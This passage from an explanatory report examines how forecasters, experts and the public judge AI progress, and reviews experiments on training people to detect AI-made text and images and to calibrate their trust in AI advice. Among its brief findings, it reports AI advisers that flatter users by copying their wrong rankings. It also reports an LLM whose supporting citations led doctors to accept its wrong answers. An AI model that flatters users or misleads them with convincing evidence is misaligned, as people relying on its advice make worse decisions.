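| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were further off. On the Olympiad question, the experts' forecast had a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' had 0.95. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50 per cent would have scored 0.25. One surprise proves little, since events with a probability of 9 per cent do happen. Here four forecasts missed in the same direction, but they are not four independent mistakes, because much the same advances in language models contributed to all four results. It is fairer to say that both groups made one large misjudgment about how fast the models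 would improve.

The experts' advantage on AI may not come entirely from knowing more. They also expected more progress in climate technology than the superforecasters did, and that made their forecasts less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $3.50 among experts and $4.50 among superforecasters. People may expect a lot from their own field, and anyone who always predicts fast progress will look well informed when progress is fast. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate.

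A sample of educated members of the public without special expertise scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant, roughly the distance between the middle of the group and its bottom 3 per cent. But individual experts and superforecasters did not beat a formula that extended the current trend. They also did not beat one that assumed nothing would change, partly because many questions were about rare events that did not occur.

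The institute now also runs a regular expert panel called LEAP. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered one round in 2025, of whom 63 were computer scientists, 57 worked in industry, and the rest were economists or worked at policy think tanks.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert needs. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's model Mythos. This passed the public's median forecast and came close to the other two, with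 more than seven months of the year left.

Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that, in an earlier survey round, the median expert expected the best model to solve 14 per cent of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant five problems out of 15, so one lucky answer would add almost seven points, and part of the apparent jump may be noise.

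Forecasters made their biggest errors about mathematics. In December 2024, a survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers with papers at leading conferences when AI would solve an open problem of the kind that carries a Millennium Prize, a million-dollar award for solving one of seven famous problems. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives their median answer as about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, so the median forecast was about 28 years too late.

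The LEAP experts were closer. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that their median forecast in 2025 was a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. If they thought every year equally likely, though, that implies only about a 4 per cent chance in the first year, which is when it happened. Todd, a panel member who writes about AI and generally expects fast progress, had put the chance at 7 per cent by the end of 2027.

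The heads of AI companies erred in the other direction. Todd judges that they were only slightly too optimistic, and that what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. By contrast, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks four of its five settled predictions as missed, including the claims that AI would write 90 per cent of code by 2025 and that it would make radiologists obsolete. But the website collects the loudest predictions, and it counts one that comes true a year late as a miss. Company leaders also have products to sell, so they might have been just as optimistic in a decade of slow progress.

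Most forecasters expected AI to have no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees that it has had none. They mainly underestimated what AI can do in tests and in research, and those abilities have been slow to reach the wider economy.

A good record on such questions is also weak evidence of who is right on the larger ones. In the 2022 study, forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, including the risk from AI. So the experts' better scores cannot settle the 20-year question that divided the Americans in Pew's survey.

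### Beliefs about last year's model

Accurate beliefs about AI can become wrong within months. According to Todd, the best AI result on FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, rose from 40 per cent at the end of 2025 to 94 per cent by September 2026. A mathematician who tested the best model carefully in December 2025 and concluded that it had a 40 per cent chance of solving any given problem would have been perfectly calibrated, with an expected Brier score of 0.24 (0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.16). If the mathematician then stopped testing and still believed this about the best model in September, the expected score would have been 0.35 (0.94 × 0.36 + 0.06 × 0.16), which is worse than saying 50 per cent every time.

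One forecaster has described his own opinion going out of date. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, recalls writing a year earlier that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He thinks this was "probably true at the time" but no longer is. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found several models statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (BenWilson, 2026) found professionals still slightly ahead on the forecasting site Metaculus in September. In 2025, the statistician Nate Silver expected AI to need 10 to 15 years to catch up, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it to need one or two (Forecasting Research Institute, *How well can large language models predict the future?*).

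Outdated experience usually makes people underrate AI, whereas the experiments described earlier mostly found that people overrate it. The same person can do both, believing an answer too readily because it is fluent while not knowing what the strongest systems can do.

People who use AI every day can also have an outdated view of its abilities. Most employees in the survey by Gillespie and colleagues used free public tools rather than ones their employer provided, and free versions usually give less access to the strongest models. An accountant who finds that a free chatbot gets tax questions wrong may be well calibrated about that chatbot, but would be wrong to conclude that AI in general can't do tax.

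Non-users have even less chance to correct an old impression. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, people gave concern about accuracy as one of their main reasons for not using chatbots, after lack of interest. About seven in ten non-users thought they were unlikely to try one in the next year. If their doubts come from the chatbots of 2023 and they don't try a newer one, they won't learn from experience whether those doubts still hold. Dreyfuss and Raux described this trap in theory.

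It is unclear how common such outdated beliefs are. To measure them, researchers would have to ask people which model they last used and when, have them predict how well it would do on a set of tasks, and then run those tasks on both that model and a current one. Predictions that fit only the old model would show that the person's experience was out of date, while predictions that fit neither would show that they had never learned much from it.

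The closest thing to a measurement comes from the LEAP panel, whose members answered the same question twice, nine months apart. They rated how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a scale where 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity.

| | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
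| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The superforecasters halved the gap between their ratings and the experts', while the public, whose ratings had started lowest, fell further behind. This fits the idea that people who follow AI closely revise their opinions and others keep old ones, but the public's ratings may have hardly moved because people saw the news about AI and weren't impressed. The Forecasting Research Institute did not report which systems panel members had used, and nobody will know before 2040 whose rating was best.

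Todd describes his own outdated expectations in more detail. In early 2025 it was unclear whether a recent acceleration in AI progress would last, and he set many forecasts halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also misjudged exponential growth. When a score doubles at regular intervals, it rises from 10 to 20 per cent in the same time it took to rise from 2 to 4, so someone who sees 10 per cent and expects 12 next time will be far too low. Todd found these mistakes by comparing the results with the numbers and dates he had written down. He says that he had corrected both by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate after that, although he is scoring himself.

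## What kinds of practice improve calibration?

Short lessons and practice with feedback can both make people better at telling AI-made text and pictures from human-made ones. Teaching people how sure to be of their answers is harder. Few experiments have measured calibration itself, and most tested people within minutes of the practice, so there is little evidence that the gains last.

### Seventeen pairs of texts

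Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025), in *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of short texts and asked which text in each pair a person had written. The researchers gave GPT-4o the first 500 words of human texts of many kinds, from blogs to fiction, and had it continue in the same style. Each pair contained about 100 words of GPT-4o's continuation and about 100 words of the human author's own continuation. Participants rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7. The researchers randomly assigned them to see either the right answer after every pair or only their results at the end.

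People with feedback were right 65.1 per cent of the time, compared with 55.4 per cent for people without it. If the feedback group improved steadily, the study's estimates imply that it went from just over half right at the start to nearly three-quarters at the end. The group without feedback did not improve.

Much of this learning consisted of giving up a wrong idea. Participants tended to assume that a person had written the text that was easier to read, but they found the AI text easier in about 70 per cent of pairs. The odds of a correct answer were higher when the human text was the easier one, by a factor of about eight without feedback and about three with it. People without feedback also seemed to expect AI to write stiffly, like an official document, so they did well when GPT-4o wrote that way and badly when it didn't. Several were consistently wrong, which suggests they were firmly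 following a mistaken rule.

Among people without feedback, the most confident answers were the least accurate, and those rated 7 for confidence were right less than half the time. Feedback removed this reversal, and the feedback group's more confident answers were somewhat more accurate, though that link could be due to chance (p = 0.086). The evidence for a difference between the groups is stronger, because the uncertainty ranges for their links between confidence and accuracy don't overlap.

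Milička and colleagues call this better calibration, but a rating of 5 out of 7 isn't a probability, so it can't be shown to be too high or too low. Feedback made people more accurate and stopped their confidence from misleading them, but it barely changed their average confidence (4.2 with feedback and 4.3 without).

Some people who write with LLMs recognise AI articles without any training, but in this broader sample, how often participants used AI did not significantly predict their accuracy in either group. Most participants were students or recent graduates. All the AI texts came from one model, so the experiment doesn't show whether the skill would work on another model's writing.

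### Half an hour of training for analysts

People can learn from feedback that they were wrong, and a teacher can also explain why. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake, an AI-made picture of a badly damaged bridge in Lancaster led Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway tracks, to halt trains until it had inspected the bridge. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* cites this incident as a reason professionals might need lessons in spotting such pictures.

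The researchers trained 32 US government intelligence analysts. Each analyst judged 40 pictures, attended a 30-minute online session with an expert, and then judged 40 more. The expert showed 50 AI-made pictures and pointed out impossible anatomy, over-polished surfaces, objects that could not work, wrong shadows and scenes that made no cultural sense. The session also included seven real photographs with flaws such as those left by file compression, so that analysts would not treat every oddity as proof of AI.

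The pictures were split evenly into sets A and B. Some analysts saw A before the training and B after it, and the others saw B first. The published gain is 9 percentage points from a baseline of 72 per cent, with gains of 14.2 points on real pictures and 4 on AI-made ones.

Those figures are probably wrong because they come from subtracting one group's improvement from the other's. The paper's own estimates imply the following accuracy for each set.

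| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | 72% | 78% |
| Set B | 68% | 73% |

The analysts who went from B to A improved by 10 points, and those who went from A to B improved by 1, which gives the published difference of 9. But set A was easier. A difference of this kind would appear even if the training had taught nothing, since one group moved to easier pictures and the other to harder ones. Comparing the same set before and after training gives gains of about 6 points for A and 5 for B. Done this way, the gain is about 3 points on real pictures and 8 on AI-made ones, the reverse of the published pattern. (These figures are approximate, because the published estimates are rounded.)

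The researchers' separate analysis of discrimination and response bias avoids this problem because it averages over both orders. Discrimination (d′) rose by 0.36, which is unlikely to be due to chance, and the small shift towards answering "AI" was not significant. So the training modestly improved discrimination, whereas most warnings about deepfakes only raise suspicion.

Analysts who used generative AI frequently improved by 7.2 points, occasional users by 6.0 and rare users by 2.9. With about ten people in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance. The results don't suggest that frequent use had already taught analysts what the expert told them. The analysts also rated their confidence in each answer, but the paper doesn't report whether those ratings became better at predicting accuracy.

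### Lessons for the public

*Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment* (Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared five short lessons in a randomised experiment with 1,200 Americans. Depending on the lesson, people read a list of common flaws in AI pictures, read the same list with example pictures, played a game of finding the flaws, practised with feedback, or read how image generators work. A control group had no lesson.

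The lessons raised accuracy on AI-made pictures by up to 13 percentage points without making people more doubtful of real ones. Practice with feedback did not reliably improve accuracy, unlike in the Czech experiment, possibly because the Czech readers could compare a human text with an AI text side by side. Someone who learns that a single picture is fake doesn't know which detail gave it away, whereas a list of flaws with examples shows them what to look for.

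Other lessons have made people better at spotting fakes but worse at recognizing real pictures. The analysts' paper cites Chen and colleagues, who found that training raised accuracy on AI-made faces by nearly 20 points and lowered it on real faces by 5. It also cites Bray and colleagues, who found that written checklists without examples or feedback produced no significant improvement.

### Learning doubt from a cautious machine

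None of these lessons taught people how confident to be. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment designed to teach this. Three hundred American novices estimated the probability that a white blood cell in a picture was a "blast", an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They judged 100 cells and saw the right answer after each one, then judged 100 more and saw an AI's prediction instead. They then judged new cells with no help, and a lower Brier score gave them a better chance of a bonus.

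The AI was right about 94 per cent of the time. A third of participants saw its original probabilities, which were much more cautious than its accuracy warranted. Another third saw corrected probabilities, mostly close to 0 or 100 per cent. The rest saw only its answer, "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the people who had seen the cautious probabilities became better calibrated. The gap between their stated probabilities and the actual frequencies shrank by about 5 percentage points on average, while it hardly changed in the other groups. Accuracy rose by 3 or 4 points in all three groups, from about 69 per cent, so the cautious display did not clearly improve discrimination any further. The people who saw it learned to be more doubtful in general, but not which cells to doubt. In terms of the three imaginary users described at the start, they moved from User A towards User B, not User C.

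These novices were still badly overconfident after receiving the right answer for 100 cells. Earlier research that the paper cites found that neither outcome feedback nor a scoring rule improved calibration. Weather forecasters become well calibrated, but they have years of practice. Successful training programmes have mostly combined expert teaching with feedback on each person's pattern of errors.

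The cautious display worked because it suited the learners. It would presumably have worsened an underconfident person's calibration. The display also understated the AI's reliability. The researchers say anyone who adjusts an AI's probabilities for teaching should disclose this and keep the accurate ones available.

### Confidence labels, known limits and reminders

An AI's stated confidence can also help people with the decision in front of them, if it is a good sign of whether the answer is right. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 adults 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a simulated AI's advice, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on ten puzzles. The researchers counted a label as well calibrated if it was high on a right answer or low on a wrong one,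 which is closer to discrimination than to calibration in the usual sense.

The AI's advice raised accuracy by 20 points on puzzles with good confidence labels and by 2 points on puzzles with bad ones. High and low labels pointed the right way on only eight of the 15 puzzles where they appeared, barely better than chance, but participants tended to follow them, accepting confident wrong advice and rejecting hesitant right advice. They rated advice with good labels as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale), so they may have sensed some of the difference. But everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so the experiment can't show whether they learned to discount the labels, and some of the gap may come from the puzzles themselves.

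Another approach is to tell people where an AI goes wrong. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* with 418 British adults and an AI that looks for skin cancer in photographs. One group first saw that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's prediction. The other groups saw examples of confident predictions, unconfident predictions or both, or saw no examples. Everyone then rated how much they trusted each of 15 predictions and how likely it was to be accurate.

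The researchers compared these ratings with six measures of the AI's real performance. People who had seen the AI's limits differed significantly from people who had seen no examples on three of the six comparisons for trust and four of the six for estimated accuracy. Ordinary examples made little difference, whether good or bad. Ratings did not come to match the AI's performance any better over the 15 cases, unsurprisingly, since participants did not find out which patches were cancer.

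Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw influenced them more than what they read beforehand, but the evidence is weak. Accuracy differed between sets of cases, so even identical ratings would have been closer to the truth for some sets than for others. The choice of cases explained about a third of the variation in how far ratings were from the benchmarks, but only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in the ratings themselves.

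Chatbots often carry a reminder to check their answers. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) randomly assigned some of their 400 American participants to see a note beginning "Remember to verify this information" below GPT-4o's advice. Others saw advice with doubtful words highlighted, or advice that argued for an answer without stating it. Participants answered two law-school logic problems and guessed the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars, first alone and then with advice that was deliberately wrong much of the time.

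On the logic problems, people who saw the reminder got better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice. On the jars, they moved less towards the AI's number, which shows more caution but not better judgment of the advice. Highlighting and unstated answers mostly lowered reliance on good and bad advice alike. In some conditions, people also gained more confidence after a wrong decision about whether to follow the AI than after a right one. Participants had no source to check the advice against, so the reminder could only make them think again. The researchers also expect people who see the same reminder every day to stop noticing it.

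Checking can make matters worse if the AI supplies the evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), doctors used an LLM that cited sources. When the doctors were wrong and the LLM was right, they adopted its answer 77 per cent of the time if they judged that a citation supported it, and 34 per cent if not. When the doctors were right and the LLM was wrong, they gave up their own answer 65 per cent of the time with such a citation and 8 per cent without one. The researchers did not randomly assign the citations, so cases with and without supporting citations may have differed in other ways. Still, a supporting citation seems to have made doctors more willing to agree with the LLM, whether or not it was right.

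### Lessons in how AI works

Schools and employers mostly teach AI literacy as a general subject, and the evidence on its effects is mixed. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop for French pupils aged 13 to 15 on how LLMs produce text and why they make mistakes. Pupils practised predicting whether a prompt would work, checking the reply and asking again. Two days later, these pupils and others who had not attended solved six science problems with a chatbot. The researchers suggested a prompt for each problem, and half the prompts left out important information.

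| | With workshop | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted an incomplete prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a complete prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Trained pupils' opinions of the chatbot's replies also depended more on whether the prompt had been complete, so they seem to have become better at telling good replies from bad. Part of the change may be caution, because they accepted fewer prompts, both complete and incomplete, and were not significantly better at telling the two apart. The researchers assigned whole classes according to the timetable, and 27 pupils who took the workshop missed the test, so the groups may have differed from the start. Clerc and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Puppart and Aru reported that a short lesson did not reduce overreliance on wrong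 answers from ChatGPT.

Lessons can also change people's views of their own abilities more than the abilities themselves. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes an experiment with 274 people in which participants who acted out the training of an LLM rated their own AI literacy higher than a control group did. Trust in AI fell by about the same amount in both groups, perhaps because both had heard about AI's limits.

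*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (2026) reports preliminary results from training people to write prompts that discourage flattery. Sixty people ranked items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI. The training made the AI less likely to copy a person's wrong ranking, but people who started with poor rankings still got poorer advice. Although the AI's advice improved, the results don't show that people became better at noticing flattery.

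People might learn most from seeing an AI fail at work they know well. *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human-GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs* (2026) describes a semester-long course that tried something similar, with a weaker LLM in one version and compulsory checking in another. One student wrote that "AI can sound convincing even when it is wrong", and students in every version, including the ordinary one, said they had learned from encountering errors. But these are students' own accounts of becoming careful. Nobody seems to have run a randomised trial that shows people an AI's failures in their own field and then measures how well they judge its next answers.

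### Whether the gains last

The table shows when researchers tested people and how far the material differed from the practice.

| Practice | Latest test | New material in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on pairs of texts | During the practice | New texts by the same model |
| Analysts' training | Minutes later | New pictures from similar generators |
| Five lessons on AI pictures | Two weeks later | New pictures |
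| Cautious AI probabilities | Minutes later | New cells, same task |
| School workshop on LLMs | Two days later | Different tasks from those practised |

The gains from the lessons tested by Geissler and colleagues had disappeared after two weeks, although one additional analysis still favoured the lesson with example pictures. The analysts' paper cites a trial by Guess and colleagues in which Facebook's tips for spotting false news improved Americans' judgment at first, but the effect did not last. Signs of AI writing and AI pictures soon go out of date, but none of the experiments in the table tested people on a later generation of AI.

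Help from an AI is no substitute for practice. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) describes people who judged news with a chatbot's help over four weeks. They were much more accurate while the chatbot was helping, but their accuracy without it, tested right afterwards, declined over the month, perhaps because they had come to depend on it or were tired.

### A routine for one person

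Anyone can give themselves the feedback that ordinary use lacks. Suppose a bookkeeper asks an LLM about ten factual questions each working day, mostly about tax rules. After reading each answer, she writes down whether she thinks it is 60, 80 or 95 per cent likely to be right. Then she rolls a die and checks the answer if it shows a six.

Rolling a die to choose which answers to check matters because people usually check answers that look odd, and so they miss mistakes in answers that look fine. The user should write down the probability that an answer is correct before rolling, or she may think harder about the answers she is going to check. She can check any other answer that worries her, but she should leave it out of the score because she didn't pick it at random.

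She checks against the tax authority's own guidance, not the LLM's citations or a second chatbot. Choosing the source in advance helps. The analysts' paper cites research in which people who searched online to verify false news sometimes became more likely to believe it.

After 24 working days she has about 240 answers and has checked 40 of them.

| Her probability | Answers checked | Right | Share right |
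|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| 80% | 12 | 9 | 75% |
| 60% | 8 | 4 | 50% |

Thirty of the 40 answers were right, or 75 per cent. Her average confidence was 83.5 per cent, so she was overconfident by 8.5 points. Her squared errors total 2.75 in the top row, 2.28 in the middle one and 2.08 in the bottom one, which gives a Brier score of 0.178.

If she had said 75 per cent every time, she would have scored 0.188, so her ratings were only slightly better than always giving the LLM's average accuracy. Lowering them to match the last column would bring her score to 0.170. She can make this easy correction at once by saying 85 when she feels like saying 95. To do much better, she has to improve her discrimination between right and wrong answers (her AUC is 0.67), starting with the three wrong answers she rated at 95 per cent. If all three were about rules that had changed that year,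 she knows to check that kind of question every time.

Her forty checks are compatible with an LLM that is right anywhere from about 60 to 86 per cent of the time. A hundred checks, which would take about three months at her pace, would narrow the range to 8 or 9 percentage points either side. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* notes that estimating one person's miscalibration often takes 100 judgments or more.

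No experiment has tested this routine as a whole. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's research suggests that calibration learned on one kind of question carries over only partly to others, so she shouldn't assume that her score on tax rules applies to spreadsheet formulas. She should also start a new table whenever her LLM's provider replaces the model, and use the old results only as a first guess about the new model.
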